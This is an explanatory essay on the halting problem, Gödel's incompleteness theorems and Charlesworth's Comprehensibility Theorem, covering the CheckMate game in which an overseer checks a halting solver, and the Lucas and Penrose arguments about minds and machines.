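# Can humans check software that answers halting problems? The Comprehensibility Theorem and the oversight of advanced AI

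## Halting problems, proofs and what it means for software to be correct

A halting problem is the question of whether a computer program, run on a particular input, eventually stops or runs forever. Some cases are easy. A program that only prints one line will halt, and a program whose only instruction is to go back to its beginning will run forever. Others have occupied mathematicians for centuries, because a short program can search all the whole numbers for something that may not exist.

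Suppose an overseer receives the source code of software that takes programs as input and reports whether they halt. The overseer may be a person, a group of people or another machine. The software may be right or wrong about a program, or it may never answer, and the overseer wants to know whether its answers are correct. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, explains a theorem from 2006. Roughly, if an overseer can deduce how correct such software is, the overseer can also deduce that the software lacks the overseer's own ability to solve halting problems. The theorem depends on older ideas from logic, particularly the meanings of "correct" and "deduce".

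A program here is a finite text of instructions that a machine follows mechanically. A halting solver is software that tries to answer halting problems. The standard mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. A real computer has finite memory, so a program on it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and cycle, and in principle one could wait to see which. This is little help in practice, because a machine with a million two-state parts has 2^1,000,000 possible states.

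The obvious way to find out whether a program halts is to run it and wait. If it stops, the question is settled, but if it is still running after a year, we have learned almost nothing, since it might stop the next day. Most of the difficulty in what follows comes from this asymmetry.

### Turing's result

The result that usually carries Alan Turing's name, with the date 1936, is that no single method correctly answers every halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the short modern proof. Assume that some program H does answer every halting problem correctly. Programs are texts, so one program can be the input of another, or of itself. Now write a program q that takes any program p as its input and does the following:

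1. It runs H to find out whether p halts when p's input is its own text.
2. If H's answer is "halts", q goes into an endless loop.
3. If H's answer is "does not halt", q stops at once.

When q runs on its own text, it either halts or runs forever. If q halts, H must have answered "halts", since H is always right, but that answer sends q into the endless loop. If q runs forever, H must have answered "does not halt", but that answer makes q stop. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist. Logicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with programs down the side and the same programs as inputs along the top, the diagonal squares show what each program does when run on its own text, and q does the opposite of each program there.

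The credit to Turing needs qualification. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur in his 1936 paper, and Turing meant the machines in it to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no method can decide whether a machine will print infinitely many digits (he called such a machine "circle-free"), and then that no method can decide whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. The symbol-printing problem can easily be translated into the halting problem, and vice versa. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument about stopping in 1952, and the phrase "halting problem" appeared in Martin Davis's 1958 book. Hamkins and Nenu still think a qualified attribution to Turing is reasonable, because the 1936 paper supplied the machinery that the later proof uses.

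The result excludes a single method that is right about all programs, but it does not make any particular halting problem unanswerable. A given program either halts on a given input or does not, so either a solver that always prints "halts" or one that always prints "does not halt" gets that case right. Those two solvers are worthless, but useful ones exist. Charlesworth cites one team, coordinated by Microsoft Research, whose software finds proofs that some practical operating-system programs halt, and another team whose software finds proofs that some practical programs do not halt.

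The same construction lets us build a program q from any halting solver S, even an imperfect one. If S answers that q halts on its own text, q loops forever. If S answers that q does not halt, q halts, so either answer is wrong. If S never answers, q waits forever and does not halt. Every halting solver therefore has a specific program on which it gives a wrong answer or none. The designers of S can add a special entry for q, but the patched solver is a new program, and we can build a new q on which it fails.

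Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, extends the undecidability of halting to program behaviour in general. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Never giving a wrong answer to a halting problem is one such property, so no automatic checker can separate all the reliable halting solvers from the unreliable ones.

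Rice's theorem applies to a checker that must handle every program, but the overseer has only one program to check. Turing's and Rice's results don't prevent someone from proving that this particular solver never errs.

### Conjectures as programs that may never stop

Halting problems might look like a technicality of interest only to programmers. Charlesworth argues otherwise by turning well-known mathematical statements into them. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can look for an exception:

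```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
stop
```

Testing any one value of n takes finite work. The program stops if it finds an exception, so it runs forever if and only if the conjecture is true. A correct answer to this halting problem would therefore settle a question that Christian Goldbach raised in 1742. Watching the program run does not settle it. By 2013, computer searches had checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception, but infinitely many remained unchecked.

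Fermat's Last Theorem works the same way. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for a counterexample by trying all combinations of a, b, c and n up to some limit, then repeatedly raising the limit so that it eventually reaches every combination. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that this program never stops. The Riemann hypothesis, which was proved with AI assistance in November 2026 (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*), also has an equivalent form that a program can test number by number.

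Charlesworth uses the Fermat case to separate a correct answer from a correct deduction. Pierre de Fermat asserted in 1637 that there are no such numbers, which amounts to answering the halting problem correctly with "does not halt". But he published no proof, and the assertion alone doesn't show that he could deduce it. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof shows that Wiles could. Similarly, an overseer who made a lucky guess that the software is reliable would not have deduced it.

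Some conjectures do not fit the pattern. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 3 and 5 or 17 and 19. A counterexample would have to be a last pair, and no finite amount of checking can confirm that a pair is the last. A program that keeps searching for the next pair runs forever whether or not the conjecture is true, because even if there is a last pair, the program continues searching after finding it.

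Goldbach's conjecture and Fermat's theorem differ from the twin prime conjecture in logical form. The first two have the form "every number passes this test", where a machine can always finish the test. (Logicians call such statements Π⁰₁.) The twin prime conjecture has the form "beyond every number there is a pair", and finding the pair may take an unbounded search. Hamkins and Nenu use twin primes to illustrate Turing's original problem, which is to decide whether a program is circle-free. A program that prints one digit for each new pair is circle-free exactly if the conjecture is true. They note that the circle-free problem is strictly harder than the halting problem, so even a perfect halting solver could not decide it in general.

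### Searching for proofs

A second way to turn a mathematical question into a halting problem is to ask whether a statement has a proof instead of whether it is true. This method also works for the twin prime conjecture.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough to apply without knowing what the symbols mean. A formal proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier sentences, so a computer can check it line by line. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the usual formal system for whole numbers. Its axioms, such as x + 0 = x for every x, describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and order, and include the principle of induction. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a much stronger system in which mathematicians can in principle write out nearly all of modern mathematics.

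Since a machine can generate the axioms and apply the rules, a program can work through all the formal proofs of a system one after another. Charlesworth describes such a program for ZF. It takes a sentence as input and halts if it finds a proof of that sentence. For example, it halts on the twin prime conjecture if and only if ZF contains a proof of the conjecture. With a small change, the program also halts if it finds a proof of the sentence's negation. If ZF is consistent, this version runs forever on the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, because ZF can neither prove nor refute it.

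Most mathematicians assume that every provable mathematical statement has a formal proof in ZF or a slight extension of it, a claim logicians call Hilbert's Thesis. If it holds, whether a conjecture has a proof is always a halting problem, which shows how useful a good halting solver would be. Simply searching through formal proofs is not a realistic way to settle conjectures, and Charlesworth does not suggest it. Wiles, for example, proved Fermat's Last Theorem using algebraic geometry.

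The Goldbach conjecture is true if its program runs forever. If the proof search halts, the sentence is provable, but that is a reason to believe the sentence only if the proof system proves nothing false.

### Truth and provability

A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. A sound system must be consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. Charlesworth assumes that PA is sound, as nearly all mathematicians do.

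If a program halts, watching it run will eventually show this, and PA can prove it too, because one can turn the step-by-step record of the run into a formal proof. A program that runs forever has no finished record, so a PA proof that it never halts may or may not exist.

For every sound formal system, there are programs that run forever although the system cannot prove it. This follows from Turing's result that no universal method can settle every halting problem. Suppose a sound formal system could prove every true statement that some program never halts. Then one could settle any halting problem by alternating between running the program for one more step and examining one more formal proof. Eventually either the program would stop or a proof that it never stops would turn up, and soundness would make the answer correct. This would be a universal method, which contradicts Turing's result.

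Kurt Gödel had already found an example. A program that searches the proofs of PA for a contradiction, and stops only if it finds one, will run forever if PA is consistent. Gödel proved in 1931, in his second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PA cannot prove that this program runs forever. Charlesworth states the theorem as a slightly different halting result, that a search for a PA proof of the sentence "PA is consistent" never halts.

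That sentence is the standard example of the difference between truth and provability. If PA is sound, the sentence is true but PA does not prove it. "Unprovable" here means unprovable in a particular system. ZF proves that PA is consistent, but if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

Consistency alone also doesn't guarantee correct answers to halting problems. If we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA, the enlarged system is still consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a PA proof of PA's consistency, which Gödel ruled out. But the enlarged system proves that the program that searches for a contradiction in PA halts, when in fact it runs forever. Someone who relied on this system to solve halting problems would get wrong answers without ever seeing it contradict itself.

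### Partial and total correctness

Computer scientists call a program partially correct if every answer it gives is right, and totally correct if it also always gives an answer. For example, a program could search through the odd numbers for a perfect number, which is one equal to the sum of its smaller divisors (6 = 1 + 2 + 3). This program is easy to write and partially correct, because any number it reports is odd and perfect. Proving it totally correct would mean proving that an odd perfect number exists.

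Turing's result means that no halting solver is totally correct. Partial correctness is possible, and on its own it is easy to achieve, because a solver that never answers is partially correct. The overseer therefore has to find out both whether the software ever gives a wrong answer and which halting problems it answers.

The alternating procedure from the incompleteness argument is a more interesting solver. It runs a program step by step and, between steps, searches the proofs of PA for one that the program never halts. It reports whichever comes first, the halt or the proof. If PA is sound, the solver is partially correct. It answers correctly for every program that halts and every program whose non-halting is provable in PA. It gives no answer for the rest, including the program that searches for a contradiction in PA.

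An overseer who reasons only within PA cannot prove that this solver never errs. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including the false claim that some program with a very long but finite run never halts. The solver could find that proof before the program halted and give a wrong answer. This argument can be carried out within PA, so a PA proof that the solver never errs would yield a PA proof that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. An overseer who reasons in ZF can prove that the solver never errs, and can also prove that the search for a contradiction in PA never halts, a halting problem the solver never answers.

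## A game the overseer wins against software it fully understands

An overseer who reasons in ZF can settle a halting problem that the PA-based solver never answers. Charlesworth describes a two-player game in which something similar happens with any halting solver, as long as the overseer understands the solver well enough.

### The rules

Both players receive the text of the same program, which takes no input. Each tries to decide, without outside help, whether the program halts. A player may answer "halts" or "does not halt" once, or give no answer. The players can be people, robots, software or anything else. They have unlimited time and memory, because the game compares what they can do, regardless of speed.

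A player wins by answering correctly when the other player answers incorrectly. The game has no time limit, so a player who has been silent for a year has not lost yet and might still answer. Under a tie-break rule, a player who has answered correctly also wins by giving correct proofs that their answer is right and that their opponent will not answer correctly.

Proving what an opponent will never do would probably be hopeless against a human, but it is a more reasonable demand against software, because the other player can read the code. For example, if a solver contains no instruction that prints "does not halt", it will never give the correct answer for a program that runs forever.

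The rules allow a player to give a wrong answer or a flawed proof, though a flawed proof doesn't count. The rules also don't require that anyone can tell who has won. If two players gave opposite answers about the program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, one of them would have won, but nobody would know which until someone settled the conjecture.

### Building CheckMate

Let one player be the overseer and the other a halting solver S, whose source code the overseer has. Charlesworth constructs a program called CheckMate on which S loses. The construction starts by turning S into a function called Check, with three changes to the code:

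1. Where S would print "halts" and stop, Check returns the value "true".
2. Where S would print "does not halt" and stop, Check returns "false".
3. Where S would stop without printing an answer, Check goes into an endless loop.

The last change is there because S can fail to answer in two ways, by running forever or by giving up and stopping. Check runs forever in both cases. CheckMate itself is then very short:

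```
CheckMate:
    if Check(CheckMate) is true:
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

If Check never returns a value, CheckMate never gets past its first line.

CheckMate resembles the program q from the proof of Turing's result, except that q takes a program as input. The players of this game receive programs without input, so CheckMate has to refer to itself. Charlesworth writes it in Ada, a programming language in which a program can hold a pointer to one of its own procedures.

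The computer scientist Christopher Strachey had published a very similar routine decades earlier, in a letter to *The Computer Journal* (Strachey, 1965). He recalled that Turing had proved to him in a railway carriage in 1953 that a halting tester is impossible, and that he had promptly forgotten the details. He had never seen a proof in print and had worried that it must be long. In his own version, which takes a few lines, a routine runs the tester on itself and does the opposite of the result.

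Strachey assumed a tester that is always right, and so reached a contradiction. In the game, S may be wrong about almost every program it receives, and CheckMate only shows how S performs on one of them:

| What S answers about CheckMate | What CheckMate does | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "halts" | loops forever | "does not halt" |
| "does not halt" | stops | "halts" |
| nothing | waits forever for Check | "does not halt" |

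### How the overseer wins

If S gives an answer when CheckMate is the input, the overseer, with unlimited time, can find that answer by working through S's code by hand. The answer is wrong, so the overseer wins by giving the opposite one.

The hard case is when S stays silent. An overseer who only watches S run can never learn that it will stay silent, for the same reason that nobody can learn just by watching a program that it will run forever. To find this out, the overseer needs to know something about S in advance.

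Charlesworth spells out what this knowledge is. An overseer who "can correctly deduce correctness-related properties" of S can do the following:

- For each program, deduce whether S gives a wrong answer about it, and prove this.
- For each program about which S prints something, deduce what S prints, and prove this.
- Deduce and prove that whatever S prints is an attempt to answer the halting problem it received.

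Suppose that the overseer has deduced that S does not give a wrong answer about CheckMate. Then S cannot answer "halts", because CheckMate would loop forever. S cannot answer "does not halt" either, because CheckMate would stop. So S gives no answer, Check never returns a value, and CheckMate runs forever. The overseer answers "does not halt" and gives this reasoning as the proof. To satisfy the tie-break, the overseer adds that S will not answer correctly, since it gives no answer.

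The two proofs in the tie-break require very different amounts of knowledge. Anyone can prove, without studying S, that S will not answer correctly about CheckMate, because CheckMate does the opposite of whatever S answers. But this doesn't tell us whether CheckMate halts. For all we know, S might print "does not halt" after a trillion years, and CheckMate would then halt. To rule this out, the overseer has to know that S is not wrong about CheckMate, and knowing this lets the overseer answer a question S can't.

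Charlesworth first states the general claim as a conjecture about people. If all actual humans, taken together, can correctly deduce the correctness-related properties of S, then they can correctly deduce that S does not have their capability in the game. Charlesworth uses the word "actual" to signal that these humans make mistakes.

S lacks the humans' capability if they can show that it loses on even one program, so S might still beat them on a million others. If the overseer is itself a program that answers halting problems, someone else can build a CheckMate from the overseer's code.

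### Three solvers

It helps to play the game against some simple solvers.

If the solver always answers "halts", Check always returns "true" and CheckMate loops forever. The overseer can see from the code that the solver has only one possible answer, so the overseer says "does not halt" and wins outright. The overseer also learns that the solver is wrong about every other program that runs forever. Charlesworth uses this solver, and the opposite one that always answers "does not halt", to show that the construction works even on software that makes infinitely many mistakes.

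This example also shows how demanding the three conditions are. To deduce, for each program, whether the answer "halts" is wrong, an overseer would have to solve every halting problem. The overseer needs much less to win this game, because the argument uses only what the overseer knows about the solver's answer on CheckMate.

One solver runs a program for up to 1,000 steps. It answers "halts" if the program stops within that limit and "does not halt" otherwise.

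CheckMate is still running after 1,000 steps. If it had stopped by then, the solver would have answered "halts", and CheckMate would have gone into its endless loop and never stopped, which is a contradiction. The solver therefore answers "does not halt", Check returns "false" and CheckMate stops. This happens only after step 1,000 because CheckMate must first simulate 1,000 steps of its own run, and each simulated step takes at least one real step.

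The overseer answers "halts", wins outright, and can confirm it by running CheckMate until it stops. The overseer concludes that the solver is always right when it answers "halts", but that "does not halt" only means the program did not stop within the step limit. Raising the limit to a billion steps doesn't help, because that produces a different solver with a different CheckMate, which stops after more than a billion steps.

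One solver runs the program and answers "halts" if the program stops. It never gives any other answer. It is partially correct because it only reports what has already happened.

When the solver receives CheckMate, it starts running the program. CheckMate begins by running the solver on CheckMate, which starts another run of CheckMate, and so on without end. The overseer can also prove by contradiction that the solver never answers. If the solver answered "halts", its run of CheckMate would have stopped, but CheckMate loops forever when it gets that answer. Since the solver never answers, CheckMate runs forever. The overseer says "does not halt" and wins by the tie-break.

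Here the overseer meets all three conditions. A short argument shows that the solver is never wrong about any program. It only ever prints "halts", and whenever it does, the overseer can run the same program and prove that it stops. With this elementary reasoning, the overseer has settled a halting problem that it could not have settled by watching, no matter how long it watched.

In a 1948 report quoted in Copeland's *The Mathematical Objection*, Turing wrote that if we are unwilling to tolerate an occasional wrong result from a machine that judges mathematical statements, the machine will sometimes be unable to answer. The watching solver never gives a wrong answer, but it gives no answer about CheckMate. The other two solvers always answer, so each must be wrong about its own version of CheckMate.

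### Patching the solver

The designers of the watching solver might object that CheckMate is a single program and they now know the right answer for it. They can add a line to the solver that prints "does not halt" when the input is the text of CheckMate.

The patched solver, S₁, is still never wrong, and it answers one more halting problem than before. But, as with q, it has a new losing program, CheckMate₁. The text of CheckMate₁ contains the code of S₁, including the added line, so it differs from the text of the old CheckMate. When S₁ receives CheckMate₁, the added line therefore does not apply, and S₁ runs the program and waits. By the same reasoning as before, S₁ never answers and CheckMate₁ runs forever, so the overseer wins again.

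Patching the other two solvers doesn't fix them either. The solver that always answers "halts" gets an exception for its old CheckMate, but it still answers "halts" about its new CheckMate, which loops forever. The solver with the time limit, once patched, answers "does not halt" about its new CheckMate, which then halts.

The designers can't get ahead of the overseer by storing the text of CheckMate₁ directly in S₁, because CheckMate₁ contains the whole of S₁, and S₁ would have to contain a text longer than itself. But suppose they keep patching the watching solver in the same way and get a series S, S₁, S₂ and so on. They could then write a solver that uses a pattern to recognise the CheckMate of any member of this series and prints "does not halt", which would be correct for all of these infinitely many programs. But this solver also has a CheckMate of its own, which is not one of those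 programs.

The designers could make a solver recognise its own CheckMate, since a program can reconstruct its own text, but the solver would still have no correct answer to print. CheckMate stops if the solver prints "does not halt" and loops if it prints "halts". A solver that is never wrong must therefore print neither answer, even if its designers know that CheckMate runs forever.

The overseer is not guaranteed to keep winning. After a simple patch, the overseer knows that the new solver is never wrong, because the old one was never wrong and the added answer is right. A more complicated revision may require a new proof that the solver is never wrong, and the overseer may not find one. The new solver will still have a CheckMate that it does not answer correctly, but the overseer may no longer be able to tell whether that CheckMate halts.

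### Why the informal argument is not a proof

Charlesworth gives several reasons for putting the word "proof" in quotation marks when presenting the general argument about humans. The conjecture is about humans, and nobody knows how to define "human" mathematically. It also relies on "correct proof" without defining it. The most serious problem is the last step, which asserts that humans can deduce the facts about CheckMate "since we have just done so", and so makes the people following the argument part of its evidence.

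That step looks harmless. To show that it is not, Charlesworth applies the same style of reasoning to this sentence:

> No human can correctly prove that this sentence is true.

Suppose the sentence is false. Then some human can correctly prove that it is true. But anything correctly proved is true, so the sentence is true, which contradicts the supposition. The sentence must therefore be true, and we seem to have found a truth that no human can prove.

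But if the reasoning in the last paragraph is correct, then a human has correctly proved the sentence, so the sentence is false. The reasoning led to a contradiction, although each step looked fine.

The argument about CheckMate is likewise about what humans can correctly prove, and is itself counted as one of the things they can correctly prove. Charlesworth cites a 1998 critique by LaForte, Hayes and Ford of attempts to draw conclusions about the mind from Gödel's theorem. They argued that a phrase like "the method mathematicians use to correctly decide problems" has no exact meaning that matches its informal use, and that treating it as if it did leads to the kind of incoherence found in the liar paradox ("this sentence is false").

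Much of the game is unaffected by this criticism. Ordinary mathematics establishes what CheckMate does for each possible answer from S. It also establishes the results for the three solvers, because we have the actual proof in each case and don't need to speculate about what humans could prove. The weak point is the general claim about every S that humans understand. It relies on a step from "humans can deduce that S is not wrong about CheckMate" to "humans can deduce that CheckMate runs forever", with no definition of what counts as a deduction and no explanation of why people who have made the first can make the second.

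Exact definitions can remove the paradox. We can replace "no human can correctly prove" with a statement about a particular formal system, such as "this sentence has no proof in PA", which Gödel showed how to express in arithmetic. If this sentence were false, PA would prove it, and PA would have proved something false. So, assuming that PA is sound, the sentence is true and PA does not prove it. There is no contradiction, because our proof of the sentence is not a proof in PA. It uses the soundness of PA, which PA cannot prove.

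Charlesworth repairs the argument about the game similarly. The repaired version is the Comprehensibility Theorem. It uses formal proofs in a specified system and replaces "human" with a mathematical definition of an agent. Its definition of "correctly deduce" lists the further steps of reasoning the agent must be able to carry out.

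## Which assumptions of infallibility are dropped and which remain

The Comprehensibility Theorem allows both the solver and the overseer to make mistakes. Charlesworth presents this as an advance on earlier attempts to apply Gödel's and Turing's results to reasoners. Those attempts needed a reasoner that never contradicts itself, or that is never wrong over some range of questions, and critics doubted that any human qualifies.

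### Lucas's argument

The philosopher John Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), argued that no machine can be a complete model of a human mind. The argument has five steps:

1. A machine has a fixed stock of operations and starting assumptions. We can write these down as rules of inference and axioms, so the statements that the machine can produce as true correspond to the theorems of a formal system.
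2. If this system is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem supplies a sentence that the system cannot prove. The sentence amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system".
3. The machine therefore cannot produce the sentence as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. The person can do something that the machine can't, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

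Lucas compared this to a game, much like the one with CheckMate. An opponent proposes a particular machine, and Lucas finds its unprovable sentence. If the opponent adds that sentence as an axiom, the result is a different machine with a different unprovable sentence. Turing had objected that this is a petty triumph over one machine at a time, and that humans get things wrong too. Lucas replied that he was asking whether a mind and a machine could be the same, not which is superior, and that one difference is enough to show they are not the same.

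Step 4 depends on the system's consistency. Gödel's theorem establishes only that if the system is consistent, the sentence has no proof. To assert the sentence outright, a person must also be able to say that the system is consistent. Lucas conceded that there is no absolute proof of this. A machine may appear consistent when we examine it but still contain a contradiction that nobody has noticed.

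A single contradiction would ruin the argument. Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and “Absolute” Truth*, gives the example of a colleague who once said that 91 is prime and, at another time, that it is not. If 91 is prime, then "91 is prime or 4 is prime" is true, since an "or" statement needs only one true part. But 91 is not prime, so the other part, "4 is prime", must be true. The same derivation works with any other sentence in place of "4 is prime".

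A standard formal system contains every consequence of its axioms, so if it proves one sentence and its negation, it proves every sentence, including the one that Lucas says the machine cannot produce. Nobody would conclude from a colleague's mistake that the colleague would assert everything.

Hilary Putnam put two objections of this kind to Lucas in conversation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. Putnam suggested that we might be consistent but unable to establish it, or that we might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". He argued that we drop a contradiction when we notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm anything.

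This is a fair description of people, but it doesn't justify step 4, because we don't drop contradictions we haven't noticed. A machine could also withdraw its mistakes. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested one that provisionally adopts unproved statements and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that such a machine still follows definite rules, so Gödel's method applies to it. But we would have to know that the statements it ends up accepting are consistent.

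Lucas later argued that we may have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all. A reply in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that we could be inconsistent even if we have to assume we aren't.

In 1967, Paul Benacerraf raised a different difficulty, that a program matching the human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand. A person has to understand a machine's program to construct the unprovable sentence for that machine. Charlesworth's theorem makes understanding the program an explicit condition.

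### Penrose's versions

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books. *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) supposes that mathematicians decide what is true by following some algorithm. They could then construct the Gödel sentence for that algorithm and see that it is true, although the algorithm cannot establish it. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not decide what is true by following an algorithm.

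*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) puts the argument in terms of halting:

1. Suppose that a program A contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a program runs forever. When A receives a program and its input, A stops only if it has established that the program runs forever on that input.
2. Write a program k that takes the text of a program as its input and uses A to examine whether that program runs forever on its own text. If A stops, k stops.
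3. Run k on its own text. A now examines whether this very run goes on forever.
4. If the run stopped, A would have "established" that it goes on forever, which would be false. If A is sound, this cannot happen, so the run goes on forever.
5. Mathematicians now know that the run goes on forever, but A never establishes it. So A does not contain all their methods.

Penrose's conclusion was that mathematicians are not using an algorithm that they could know to be sound.

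Program k is similar to CheckMate, and comparing them shows where Penrose needs infallibility. In step 4, the soundness of A rules out k stopping. Without this assumption k, like CheckMate, could either stop because of a wrong answer or run forever because no answer is given. Charlesworth allows both possibilities and requires the overseer to know which one holds.

Step 4 requires A to be right only when it claims that a program runs forever. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, notes that for formal systems that include PA, this requirement is equivalent to consistency. If such a system wrongly proved that a program runs forever, it could also prove from the record of the finished run that the program halts, and so would contradict itself. For people, the requirement means never being wrong when they claim that a program runs forever.

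*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require anyone to examine the program. Suppose a mathematician's abilities match those of a formal system, and add this assumption to the system. The mathematician is confident of being sound, so concludes that the enlarged system is sound and that its Gödel sentence is true. The enlarged system cannot prove this sentence, but the mathematician has just inferred it from the same assumption. The argument depends entirely on the mathematician's confidence in their own soundness, which Putnam's objections put in doubt.

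Roman Kossak, editor of *Humans, Machines, and Gödel*, a 2020 special issue of Studia Semiotyczne, writes that logicians have rejected both Lucas's and Penrose's arguments. In the same issue, Stanisław Krajewski proves that anyone who applied Lucas's procedure systematically would become inconsistent. One difficulty for Lucas is that the Gödel sentence of an inconsistent machine is false. To avoid asserting falsehoods, he would have to recognise every inconsistent machine, which no mechanical test can do.

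LaForte, Hayes and Ford object that "the method mathematicians use" has no exact meaning, an objection that would apply even if mathematicians never made mistakes. Penrose treats this method as something definite that one could write down as a program and reason about. According to Charlesworth, Gödel said in the 1930s that an informal notion of provability was "not accessible for mathematical treatment". So imagining an ideal mathematician who never errs does not help until someone defines what this mathematician can prove. Charlesworth answers the objection with exact definitions, which is a separate change from allowing agents to err.

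Turing pointed to the role of infallibility long before Lucas, in a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. He said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that several theorems establish almost exactly that. But he added that these theorems do not address how much intelligence a machine might display if it does not claim to be infallible. Charlesworth takes the remark as a sign that Turing knew of no comparable theorem about fallible reasoners.

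### How mathematicians go wrong

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians widely accepted the proof, and it contributed to Kempe's election to the Royal Society, but Percy Heawood found a flaw in it in 1890. Another mathematician published a different proof in 1880, and more than a decade passed before someone showed that it was wrong too. Nobody had a correct proof until the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check many cases.

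Like Fermat's Last Theorem, the four-colour theorem can be posed as a halting problem, by asking whether a program that searches for a map needing a fifth colour ever halts. Kempe's proof was wrong, but his answer, in effect "does not halt", was right, and only the answer would count in Charlesworth's game.

Kempe's mistake also shows why a formal system is a poor model of a group of mathematicians. His proof relied on a step that fails for some maps, as anyone can confirm by working through one of them. A formal system that contained both the faulty step and ordinary reasoning about maps would be inconsistent, so it would prove every statement, including that 4 is prime. The mathematicians of the 1880s accepted Kempe's proof but did not accept every other statement as a result.

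Other cases bear more directly on Lucas's step 4, which requires people to judge whether a system is consistent. Charlesworth quotes the logician Martin Davis, who lists Frege, Curry, Church, Quine and Rosser as great logicians who proposed serious systems of logic that later turned out to be inconsistent.

Psychologists have also questioned whether Lucas's step 1 accurately describes people. Philip Johnson-Laird's experiments suggest that people often reason by imagining situations rather than simply applying formal rules to sentences.

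### What Charlesworth drops

An agent in Charlesworth's model is any function that takes questions, coded as numbers, and gives at most one answer to each. Its answers don't have to be consistent with each other. Charlesworth gives the example of a person who says "false" when asked whether 18 + 25 = 43. In the function that represents this person, that wrong value has no effect on the other values, whereas a formal system with the same error would prove every statement.

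This model allows several kinds of failure:

- The solver may be wrong without limit, since even the worst solver has a CheckMate.
- The overseer may be wrong about infinitely many other questions and may contradict itself. For example, a program can have many numerical codes, and the overseer may answer "halts" when it receives one code and "does not halt" when it receives another code for the same program.
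- The overseer may misread a question or change its mind. Only its first official answer to a question counts.
- The overseer need not know when it is right. Charlesworth compares this to applying a theorem about differential equations to a part of the universe that nobody can observe. If the conditions of the theorem hold there, so does its conclusion, whether or not anyone is aware of it.

The overseer's proofs must be proofs in a formal system F that is sound for arithmetic, meaning that F never proves a false arithmetical statement. This requirement doesn't assume that the overseer is infallible. Charlesworth compares this to chess, where the rules guarantee that no square holds two pieces after a legal move, but don't guarantee that a player will never attempt an illegal one. Similarly, the overseer can make mistakes in using F even though F is sound, and an attempted proof that breaks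 F's rules doesn't count as a proof.

### What the theorem still assumes

The chess comparison shows that a sound F does not make the overseer infallible, but the theorem still requires F to be sound. A solver could ignore the program it receives and search the proofs of PA for a contradiction, printing "does not halt" if it finds one. If PA is sound, as Charlesworth assumes, this solver never answers, so its CheckMate runs forever.

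Suppose the overseer works in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", a system that is consistent but unsound. In this system, the overseer can prove that the search succeeds, that the solver therefore answers "does not halt" about CheckMate, and that CheckMate therefore halts. The overseer answers "halts" and gives a proof that follows every rule of the system, but the answer is wrong.

How much one has to assume depends on the choice of F. The simplest F consists of PA and a set of special axioms, and it is sound if PA is sound and the special axioms are true. Charlesworth also allows much stronger systems, such as one that includes ZF. For such a system, one has to assume that everything it proves about arithmetic is true.

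The special axioms relate each solver's answer about its own CheckMate to what that CheckMate does. One, for example, amounts to "if this solver is not wrong about its CheckMate, then its CheckMate runs forever". They are true because of how CheckMate works, even if the solver or the overseer is unreliable. In section ES2 of an electronic supplement, Charlesworth discusses whether taking them to be true assumes that agents are infallible. The article itself compares them to PA's induction axioms, which a user of PA may also assume without deriving.

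The comparison is reasonable, since a true statement about programs is not a claim about anyone's reliability. But the special axioms give the overseer some of the reasoning that people had to supply themselves in the informal argument. The definition of "correctly deduce" then requires that the overseer can correctly combine these axioms with what it knows about the solver in at most three further steps.

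The requirement about the solver S is much more demanding. For every program P, the overseer must be able to give a correct formal proof either that S is wrong about P or that it is not. Charlesworth acknowledges that the overseer's deductions about S must be correct even when infinitely many inputs affect what S does.

How hard the requirement is to meet depends on the solver. For the watching solver, which answers "halts" only after the program has stopped, the overseer can adapt one short argument to each P. No program can meet the requirement for the solver that always answers "halts", although anyone can see what that solver does by reading its code. The definition therefore excludes some overseers who understand the solver in the ordinary sense.

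Even in the easy case, no actual human overseer satisfies the literal definition for any solver. The definition requires a proof about every P, and a person gives only finitely many answers in a lifetime. Charlesworth notes that the theorem "holds by default" for an agent that fails the condition, but it then implies nothing about that agent.

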